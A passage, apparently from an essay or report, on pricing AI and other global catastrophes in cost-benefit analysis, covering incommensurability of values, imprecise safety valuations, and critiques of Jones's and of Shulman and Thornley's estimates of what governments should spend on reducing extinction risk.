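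Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the range is wide. A range from $7.4 trillion to $7.6 trillion would be enough to leave A and B unranked after a saving of $1 million. With the range of $1 trillion to $100 trillion, neither option would be better at every price even if B became almost $1.3 billion cheaper or A cost nothing. It is much harder to believe that a well-informed official would find neither option better after savings that large. Incommensurability therefore probably accounts for only part of the range, and ignorance and disagreement for the rest.

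### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about why neither option is better, and an official would act differently depending on which explanation she accepted. According to Joseph Raz, such options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. If so, thinking longer about the merits of A and B would not help the official, and she would need another basis for her choice, such as a legal duty or a vote in parliament. She also could not assume that little was at stake. Aldred (2002) notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality* that we can infer nothing about indirect comparisons from incomparability. If A is incomparable with B, and B with having no rule, A may still be much better or much worse than no rule.

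Ruth Chang argues that two options can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist may be on a par, and would remain so if the legal career were slightly better. Aldred uses the more common name, rough equality. He reports that Chang examined seven leading arguments for incomparability and that none succeeded, although some supported rough equality.

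If A and B are on a par, the official has compared them successfully and can reasonably choose either. This may not protect her from a large mistake. Broome once suggested that two options both roughly equal to a third must be fairly close in value. Aldred doubts this, because "close in value" seems to presuppose the ordinary comparison that was unavailable. In the worked example, A and B are not close at every price, since B is ahead by $18.5 billion at the top of the range.

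Broome's own explanation is that "better" is vague, just as "bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Herlitz describes a standard treatment of vagueness, in which a statement counts as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. If each price in the range is an acceptable way of making "better" precise, "B is better than C" is true, while "B is better than A" is neither true nor false. Comparing the rules at equal prices gives the same result. The official may settle on one price, but she cannot claim to have discovered it. The ends of the range are probably vague too, so $1 trillion is not an exact cutoff.

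Other philosophers, including Donald Regan, think that either one option is better or the two are equal, but people do not know which is true. On that view, the official can sensibly wait for more evidence or advice, but on the other three views, waiting for a better estimate of the exact rate is pointless.

Broome sees no practical difference between equal and incommensurable options in an isolated decision, since the official may choose either. Aldred replies that people often fail to recognise an incommensurable pair. Because the options are so different in kind, people may assume one must be much better and judge arbitrarily which one it is. An official who did this would report a clear ranking where there was none.

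### Whether rough equality is enough

Aldred argues that rough equality is too weak a comparison to support cost-benefit analysis. The method requires a single sum of money for each person's gain or loss, because analysts add these sums, discount them and sometimes weight them differently.

He uses the example of a road that would destroy a copse. Suppose a resident finds the road and the copse roughly equal, so she would pay nothing to save the copse. The planners then replace the road with a railway, which she prefers to the road. She would still pay nothing to save the copse, so her preference for the railway does not appear in the analysis.

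There is also a problem if she clearly prefers the copse. A small payment would not make up for losing it and a very large one would more than make up for it, but over a wide range in between she finds the road plus the money roughly equal to the copse. An analyst could use the smallest sum that clearly leaves her better off. Aldred objects that the range may be wider for some people than for others. Suppose a project helps one person exactly as much as it harms another, and the gainer's range is $80 to $120 while the loser's is $50 to $200. The upper limits give a net loss of $80 and the lower limits a net gain of $30, although total wellbeing is unchanged. The analyst has no good reason to prefer either set of limits.

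Money can also fail as a measure because it stops being useful enough. Aldred gives the example of a person whose wellbeing is

v = a − b ÷ (c + Y)

where Y is her income and a, b and c are positive constants. Every extra dollar makes her better off, but her wellbeing never reaches a, so the most that money can ever add is b ÷ (c + Y). A loss larger than this has no price, even though the loss is finite. Something else, such as a new hospital, might still compensate her if no sum would let her buy one. Some economists reply that anyone would accept money for a one-in-a-billion risk of the loss, and that small increases in the risk must eventually lead to a price for the certain loss. Aldred answers that the same steps work in reverse: if no sum compensates for the certain loss, no sum compensates for the tiny risk.

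These objections are strong against a single total but much weaker against a ranking. In the railway example, the analyst misses the resident's preference between the road and the railway because he compares each only with the copse. He can learn it by asking her to compare the two directly. Similarly, officials can rank B above C without an exchange rate between lives and money, because C costs more and achieves less. This holds even if the monetary value of a catastrophe has no upper limit.

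Officials can sometimes rank two rules with only a very rough exchange rate between harm and money, even when one rule costs more. If a rule cost $20 million more than rule A and lowered the probability of catastrophe by a further 1 in 10,000, it would be better than A as long as a catastrophe were valued at more than $200 billion, which is well below the bottom of the range.

A health care example from Herlitz shows how much of a ranking is still possible. Health agencies often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. The table compares three medical technologies that cost the same.

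| Technology | Gain in quality of life | Gain in length of life | Total QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Q− | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Q has the highest total, followed by P and then Q−. If there is no exact rate between quality and length of life, planners can say only that Q is better than Q−. The three options fit the small-improvement pattern, since Q offers a year more than Q− but neither is better than P. Planners can still drop Q− without a total for any of the three.

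Aldred's objection matters more when rules protect people from different harms. If B mainly prevented engineered pandemics and C mainly prevented the loss of human control over AI, the two harms might have different prices, and the analyst could no longer apply one price to both rules. The same problem arises if one rule restricts research or privacy and those losses have no exact price either. The analyst would then have to compare the rules at every acceptable combination of prices, and fewer pairs of rules would keep the same order throughout. Rough equality can therefore be enough to eliminate some rules, but not to produce the single net-benefit figure that official assessments usually aim for.

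When the analysis leaves several options, policymakers have to choose between them on other grounds. Herlitz warns that prejudice and discrimination could become a bigger problem in health care if planners used such incomplete rankings. For AI rules, an obvious risk is that lobbying by the companies concerned could influence the choice.

### How people price their own safety

If people had exact exchange rates between safety and money, careful surveys might find them. In *Imprecise Preferences and the WTP-WTA Disparity*, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) asked people how much they would pay for a lower risk of a non-fatal road injury and how much they would accept for a higher one. The least that people would accept for an increase in risk was often more than the most they would pay for an equal reduction. Their preferences were "significantly imprecise", but this explained only part of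 the gap.

Jones-Lee and Loomes also worked on a 1991 British national survey, which O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues describe in *The Value of Road Safety*. In 414 face-to-face interviews, people considered an imaginary safety feature that they would have to renew every year. They gave the largest amount they were sure they would pay, the smallest amount they were sure they would not pay, and the amount at which they would find it hardest to decide. Their answers implied a value of between £211,000 and £391,000 for avoiding a serious injury, with a best estimate of £273,000.

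Interviewers instead asked another 409 people to imagine that they had a road injury and could choose a treatment that would either restore them to normal health or leave them worse off, for example dead. They asked what risk of failure people would accept. The researchers converted the answers into money using the government's figure for preventing a death, which gave a range of £62,000 to £93,000. The two ranges do not overlap, so the choice of question made more difference than the uncertainty people reported within either method.

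People were also insensitive to how much safety they were buying. For one injury, the survey offered a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000 and another of 12 in 100,000. The larger reduction should have been worth about three times as much, but the published averages imply that people would have paid only about a quarter more. Interviewers reported that some people seemed to have a fixed budget for safety. In *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation* (1997), Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes again found considerable imprecision and the same insensitivity. This is a serious problem for pricing a catastrophe. Analysts divide the payment by the reduction in risk, so if people offer nearly the same sum for any reduction, a survey that asks about a smaller one will produce a higher price.

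People might report ranges only because researchers invite them to, since they are not paid to report them accurately. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) tested this in *On preference imprecision*, using lotteries, which are much simpler than safety. One lottery paid £35 with 60% probability and £17 otherwise. Participants compared it with sure amounts from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p, and for each amount said whether they preferred the lottery, preferred the money or were not sure. The "not sure" ranges varied systematically between lotteries but did not change systematically when people repeated the task. People with wider ranges also tended to be less consistent in valuations that affected their pay.

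These results suggest that participants did not report ranges just to be polite to the researchers. They do not show that people lack an exact rate, because people who had one but could not identify it might give the same answers. Participants who reported a range also had to name the exact amount at which they would switch from the lottery to the money, and that amount could determine their pay. People can therefore act on a single figure even when they are unsure it is right.

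### A series of decisions

If an official may choose freely whenever neither option is better, several reasonable decisions can add up to an unreasonable result. Suppose a government considers a measure that costs $2 billion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The measure breaks even if a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, which is within the range, so the government may accept or refuse it, and it accepts. A year later, it refuses a measure that offers a further reduction of 1 in 10,000 for $1 billion, which it may also do because the break-even value of $10 trillion is within the range. Whatever a catastrophe would cost, the government is $1 billion worse off than if it had refused the first measure and accepted the second, which would have given the same protection.

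Herlitz calls this "value leakage". In his example, each pair of choices wastes only $10, but a health system that repeats the pair a thousand times loses $10,000 and the care the money could have bought. He compares it to a coordination problem, since officials who decide separately may be unable to avoid waste that they would avoid if they saw both choices together.

British safety policy may have wasted money on a large scale by valuing lives inconsistently. Aldred quotes Jones-Lee's finding that past decisions implied values per life from less than £1,000, when the government chose not to require child-proof drug containers, to more than £20 million for safety standards in high-rise flats. Other things being equal, the government should have spent the money for flats on containers, which would have saved far more lives. Aldred replies that other things are almost never equal. Child-proof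 containers are a nuisance for millions of adults and hard for some disabled people to open, and he doubts that the analysts counted those costs. A critic who accuses a government of such waste therefore has to show that the figures left out no important drawback of the cheaper measure.

Officials can prevent this waste by using the same price for catastrophe in every decision. In the AI example, the government would then accept both measures at a price above $20 trillion, only the cheaper one at a price between $10 trillion and $20 trillion, and neither at a lower price. It would never accept the expensive measure and refuse the cheaper one. The government does not have to fix the price in advance. Accepting the $2 billion measure commits it to a price of at least $20 trillion, so it should accept the cheaper measure too. If it had first refused the cheaper measure, it should also have refused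 the expensive one. The outcome would depend on the order of the proposals, but the government would not pay twice as much as necessary.

Herlitz finds this solution unsatisfactory as well, because the choice of value is arbitrary. If A and B are incommensurable, officials have no more reason to adopt one than the other. Yet fixing the price at $7 trillion makes A the better rule, and fixing it at $8 trillion makes B better. Better surveys could not remove this inaccuracy, as they could an ordinary measurement error.

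A fixed price is arbitrary, as the objection says, but that is a weak reason to reject one. Governments draw other arbitrary lines, such as the voting age, because they need some line. Without a fixed price, they risk losses that leave them worse off at every price in the range. The US Department of Transportation already uses one value of a statistical life in its assessments. A government that did the same for catastrophes should say which conclusions depend on the chosen price, such as the choice between A and B, and which don't, such as the rejection of C. Its departments would also have to use the same price, because otherwise one using $25 trillion could buy the $2 billion measure while another using $5 trillion refused the $1 billion one.

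## Jones's estimate of what to spend on reducing AI risk

American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses this figure to estimate what the country should spend to keep AI from killing everyone. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even for people who care nothing about future generations. However, his model counts the costs of spending in decades and its benefits in years. After this error is corrected, the spending is justified only if the risk of extinction is higher than the 1% in his baseline.

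Jones now works for an AI developer. The newsletter Platypus Economics reported in September 2026 that he was on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic and that he had written his papers on AI risk before the move. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* (2026) names his employer as The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm.

### From Covid-19 to a 1% risk

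Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States and had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People responded by cutting back on economic activity, which cost the country nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that spending a similar sum to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile if that risk is at least as large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

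Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated that society should have been willing to give up at most 28% of one year's consumption to avoid the deaths if the virus killed 0.44% of people, and at most 41% if it killed 0.81%.

A more direct estimate uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, and Jones suggests 5% to 10% of income a year. But these figures assume the spending would remove the whole risk. Real spending would remove only part of it, so he needs a model of how much spending reduces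 the risk.

### The model

A representative person divides her income y between consumption and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, V is the value of the rest of her life and β discounts it because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies

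u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. If the left side is already larger when she spends nothing, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones assumes the following link between spending and risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of it that money could remove. The first dollars remove the most risk, and α sets how quickly further spending removes the rest of the removable risk. In his baseline, Jones chooses α by assuming that half of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. He also assumes that half the risk is removable, so a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the figures he gives in his August 2025 slides.

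The model leaves out several things that matter to a regulator. Income is fixed, so safety spending never delays a useful AI system. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, objects in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development itself. Jones weighed growth against extinction in a 2024 paper, but as a separate question. The model also omits catastrophes short of extinction, such as an extreme concentration of power, and any chance to learn about the danger before it arrives. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives.

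### The reported results

In his baseline case, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best yearly spending when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% |
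| Share of risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% | 5.9% at 20%; 20.8% at 80% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% | 7.2% at 20%; 12.5% at 80% |
| VSL | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% at 5; 10.2% at 20 |
| Weight on future generations | none | none | 29.5% with one future generation |

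The last row assumes that there will be as many future people as there are people alive today, and that each future life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American. Together these assumptions triple what is at stake.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range with every value equally likely.

| Simulation | Average best spending | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
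|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the main case, the best level of spending falls between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of runs, so the best policy is nearly always to spend a great deal or nothing. Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right number was, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

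The results differ more because of the initial risk and the share of it that can be removed than because of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The model multiplies the three together, so halving the risk or halving the VSL gives the same best spending, 8.3% of GDP. But the VSL varies only by a factor of three, while the risk and the removable share can both fall to zero. Jones attributes the runs with no spending to low risks combined with ineffective ways of reducing them. Best spending also depends on how fast the money works. It is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The last figure is lower because a very effective programme needs less money.

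### Ten years of costs

The baseline result conflicts with the value-of-a-statistical-life (VSL) arithmetic at the start of the paper. By that arithmetic, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. But the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years and remove only a third of the risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

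The mistake is in the units. One period in the model lasts ten years, so one unit of income is ten years of GDP, and Jones's link between spending and risk uses the same unit. But he enters the value of a life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption. In the equation this counts as 180 decades of consumption, equivalent to a VSL of about $100 million, when the correct figure is 18 decades.

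With that figure, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollars cost more than they are worth. At the rate those dollars lower the risk, spending a full year's GDP would lower it by about 0.35 percentage points, which is worth about $35,000 to a person who has to pay $85,000. By a rough calculation, the best level would also be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs in the main simulation, instead of in one-third. The August slides contain the same results as the March 2025 draft, and the abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the conclusion about 1% of GDP.

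The correction weakens the argument for people who put the risk at 1%, but not for those who put it much higher. In a ten-year period, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's results for a 1% risk apply to a 10% risk after the correction. The next table shows the corrected results, with his other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Risk with no spending | Best yearly spending at a VSL of $5 million | At $10 million | At $15 million |
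|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 2.7% of GDP |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 15.8% | 20.2% |

At a VSL of $10 million, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 1%, the VSL would have to exceed about $24 million. Counting one future generation, as Jones does, would raise the value above that threshold and justify spending about 2.7% of GDP.

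If the initial risk is 1%, spending nothing is best at every VSL in the range. If it is 2%, whether to spend anything depends on the VSL. If it is 5%, some spending is best at every VSL, but the best amount varies by a factor of about 20. Because so much depends on the initial risk, the quality of the expert survey is important, and Lashkari quotes critics who think its questions lean towards alarm.

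### Using the estimate to choose a rule

A regulator usually chooses between rules, each with its own cost and effect, rather than choosing a share of GDP to spend. She may still be able to rank those rules when the range of best budgets is wide. Suppose a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk if spent on one programme and 50% if spent on another. For the same money, the first leaves a lower risk, so it is better at every VSL above zero. Jones's best budget is 12.5% of GDP for the first programme and 15.8% for the second, so the size of the best budget would be a misleading guide to which is better.

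The VSL range can also set a standard for individual rules. Jones's slides describe spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $5 million to $15 million each, the loss of all their lives comes to between $1.7 quadrillion and $5.1 quadrillion. Spending $100 billion then breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by between 2 and 6 in 100,000, depending on the VSL. A rule that costs $1 billion breaks even at between 2 and 6 in 10 million. Such a rule passes at every VSL in the range if it lowers the probability by 1 in a million, and fails at every VSL if it lowers it by only 1 in 10 million. The choice of VSL changes the result only when the reduction falls within the break-even range.

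However, the regulator should not use Jones's curve to estimate a rule's effect. On his baseline assumptions, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would cost more than $800 billion, whereas Rule A in the worked example does it for $0.5 billion. Rule A is hypothetical, but the curve isn't based on measurements either. Jones guesses how much spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk, and the shape of the curve then determines the effect of the first billion dollars. A few cheap safety tests could reduce risk far more per dollar than the curve implies, so even a best budget of zero in the corrected baseline is only weak evidence against requiring them.

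### Unknown effectiveness

Lashkari points out that the costs of responding to Covid-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Gan (2026) adds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and that regulators have to write their rules before they find out.

Jones responds by letting effectiveness range from nothing to almost complete success. This shows that the conclusion does not depend on one guess, but his averages still treat every value in the range as equally likely, and he has no evidence for that weighting. The average of 8.1% of GDP therefore summarizes his assumptions, even before the correction for units.

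Lashkari mentions an alternative that needs no weighting, applying maximin to the probability of catastrophe. If only the initial risk is uncertain, this means planning for the highest plausible risk. At a VSL of $10 million, an official who could not rule out a 10% risk would spend 15.8% of GDP, even if she thought 1% much more likely. But if the worst plausible case is that spending does not reduce the risk, she would spend nothing under the same method.

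Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year for a future in which a good outcome from AI is certain, even on very low estimates of the risk. No known programme offers that certainty, so the figure measures what safety is worth and is not a recommended budget.

Uncertainty about how well safety research works need not prevent a government from acting. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who must set the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to safety before knowing how effective the research is. Among the rules he tests, committing early has little downside unless safety work also makes AI more capable. Because the scenario is built on judgments about risk, this result supports early commitment but does not show how much protection it would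 provide.

### Willingness to pay for small and large risks

The objection that the VSL is estimated from small risks is weak against Jones's baseline, where a 1% risk over ten years is only about 1 in 1,000 a year. It is stronger after the correction, because the case for spending then depends on risks of 5% or 10%. The Covid-19 estimates suggest that multiplying a fixed VSL by such risks gives too high a figure. In those estimates, the amount worth giving up rose by less than half when the assumed mortality rate nearly doubled. Jones's model allows for part of this, since each further dollar of spending reduces welfare more as consumption falls.

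People may also value avoiding extinction differently from avoiding individual deaths. Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed Jones's paper in September 2025, finds its main conclusion hard to dispute but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as the sum of all individual lives. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) tests this using US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates generously that the United States spent $3 billion and thereby lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. At that value, spending in the corrected model would be worthwhile only if the AI risk exceeded about 24%.

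Chevalier offers other explanations for the low spending. The public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and each country can leave the cost to others because an asteroid defence protects everyone. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it.

Her calculation also assumes that another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first. Without that assumption, low spending may only mean that the protection was cheap. By Platypus Economics' figures, airbags cost Americans $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, but this does not show that the government would have refused to pay more.

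## Two spending programmes tested without an agreed price

Jones's model calculates the best amount to spend, which requires a figure for every input, including the value of a life. A government considering a single programme has an easier question, which is whether the programme is worth its cost. It can use the lowest value of a life it could defend and check whether the benefits still cover the cost. Or it can leave that value open and work out what would have to be true for them to do so.

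Shulman and Thornley apply the first method to a package of measures for the US government that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. RAND, an American research institute, has applied the second to measures against AI risk.

### A test at the cautious end

The package targets global catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. It covers nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Its measures include prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research.

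1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an event that kills 5 billion gives each person at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
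4. At a VSL of $7 million, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting that sum at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test by $246 billion. Most of the inputs make the estimated benefit lower. The VSL is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which had a central figure of $11.8 million and a top of about $16.5 million. The discount rate is the higher of the two that the authors say the White House's regulatory review office tells agencies to use. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. They leave out deaths in other countries and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

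The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The benefits are the authors' figures, with two exceptions. The benefit in the $50,000 row is half the one above it, and the $3.2 trillion benefit is five times the first one in the table.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious case | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
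| $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) instead of a VSL | $412 billion | 1.0 |
| $50,000 per QALY | $206 billion | 0.5 |
| Risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| The same reduction, VSL of $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is the better estimate of what the package would achieve, so they regard the last two rows as more realistic than the first four.

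An official could choose a lower price than $7 million, as in the $50,000 row. American researchers often use $50,000 per QALY as the limit for paying for a medical treatment, and at that price the package fails on the cautious assumptions. The authors reply that the figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it since it became popular in the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth would put it above $100,000. That is a good reason to reject $50,000, but at $100,000 the package passes by only $12 billion. The claim that it passes "comfortably" therefore holds at the VSL but not at every price in official use.

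A cautious price also cannot make up for an optimistic estimate of effectiveness. With the other cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 6 in 10,000. How large a reduction that is depends on the initial risk. The paper's estimate of that risk comes mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) over the next hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. To break even, the package would then have to remove about one-thirtieth of the decade's risk. If that risk were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove a third of it.

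Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes this decade at about 1%, which is similar to the 1% risk at which the best budget in Jones's corrected model is zero. The two results differ mostly because Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is more effective. On Jones's curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 5 in 100,000, while Shulman and Thornley assume 1 in 1,000, about 20 times as much. Their package covers three dangers and Jones's covers one, which could explain part of the gap. Neither Jones's curve nor their figure is based on measurements.

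### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, usually give a different argument for preventing catastrophes. They regard the future lives that extinction would prevent as an overwhelming loss. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but have two reasons for not basing a democracy's policy on this argument.

One problem with counting future lives is that many people reject the premise. Another is the size of the sacrifices it would justify. Suppose that future lives made a catastrophe a thousand times worse than it is for the living. Even on the cautious assumptions, reducing the risk by 1 in 1,000 would then be worth $646 trillion, more than 20 times what the United States produces in a year. The package would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 6 in 10 million. A larger future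 population would justify spending even more, with no obvious limit.

The paper lists what a government that accepted such prices might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would never leave and would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and arts funding. Very cautious regulation could also delay cures for people who are ill now. A government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens, so the policy would not last. There are also moral objections to imposing it on them.

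This argument concerns what a democracy can sustain and does not settle whether the longtermists are right about how bad extinction would be. It also depends on what voters currently think. Shulman and Thornley accept this and propose counting future generations to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them. They draw on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when a government disregards their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should include what they would pay to uphold them. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on building access, it similarly considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do.

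If Americans would pay an average of $5 each per year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe. This approach replaces a price that has no upper limit with a modest one, but the modest price may be no more stable. In a survey the authors cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The authors see this as a sign that longtermist arguments could persuade more people, but for an analyst it means that this price, too, depends on how the survey puts the question.

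Including future generations raises the top of the price range but not the bottom. The package passes the cost-benefit test either way, since an official who counts only living Americans still values it at $517 billion, and one who also counts future generations values it at more.

However, the value placed on future generations can change the order of the measures within a package. By Ord's estimates, only about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe, whereas his 10% for AI covers only existential catastrophes. Suppose that one programme lowers the probability of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, an equally expensive one lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.05 points, and either disaster would kill the same number of living people. The nuclear programme is twice as valuable if only the living count, but the AI programme is better if future generations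 add slightly more to the loss than the deaths of the living do. Jones's assumption of a single future generation, which tripled the stakes, would reverse the order.

Shulman and Thornley recognise that longtermists would shift money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, but they expect the shift to make little difference to existential risk. They think the best measures against AI and pandemics would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, and illustrate this with a graph of how different measures perform by the two standards, though the positions on it are provisional. They also think further spending quickly becomes less effective. A government would need to settle the order of the measures only if its budget could not cover all those that pass.

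### The average and the margin

A package can pass as a whole even though part of it costs more than it is worth. If the first $200 billion of the $400 billion achieved nine-tenths of the reduction in risk, that half would be worth about $581 billion and the second half about $65 billion. The whole package would still have a net benefit of $246 billion, but dropping the second half would raise that to $381 billion.

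An example from Shulman and Thornley shows why one safety measure can reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research practices might halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater might halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is added second lowers it by only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley use this example to argue that longtermists would gain little by spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports. The same reasoning applies equally to the measures within their own package.

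Their cost estimates for each part make it possible to test the parts separately. The last column of the table shows how much each part would have to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe to break even, under the cautious assumptions from the calculation above.

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion | 273 in a million |
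| Wastewater monitoring network | $122.4 billion | 189 in a million |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 1.2 in a million |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 15 in a million |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 15 in a million |

These costs add up to $319.6 billion, which the authors round up to $400 billion. Pandemic measures account for about 94% of the total and AI for about 3%. The overall result therefore provides very little information about AI, because the package could pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing, and fail even if that spending were extremely cost-effective.

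The chapter partly answers the objection about the margin. It says that the most cost-effective measures have better ratios than the package as a whole, and that the weaker parts pass more easily if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. It also tests the pandemic measures apart from the rest of the package, without relying on a global catastrophe. An October 2020 estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly probability of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the measures would cost. The true margin may be wider, since the estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. But this test still treats the pandemic measures as a group, so it does not show that the monitoring network would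 be worth adding once the vaccines and protective equipment were in place.

### Speculative probabilities

The other common objection is that the probabilities are speculative, which is Farber's problem of deep uncertainty. Shulman and Thornley reply that there is evidence besides past cases, such as near misses with nuclear weapons, statistical models and trends in technology, and that the estimates only have to show that the risk exceeds some low value. This point is sound for nuclear war, where there have been enough false alarms and crises to make a negligible risk hard to defend. Shulman and Thornley think it would be "reckless" to put the risk this century below 1%.

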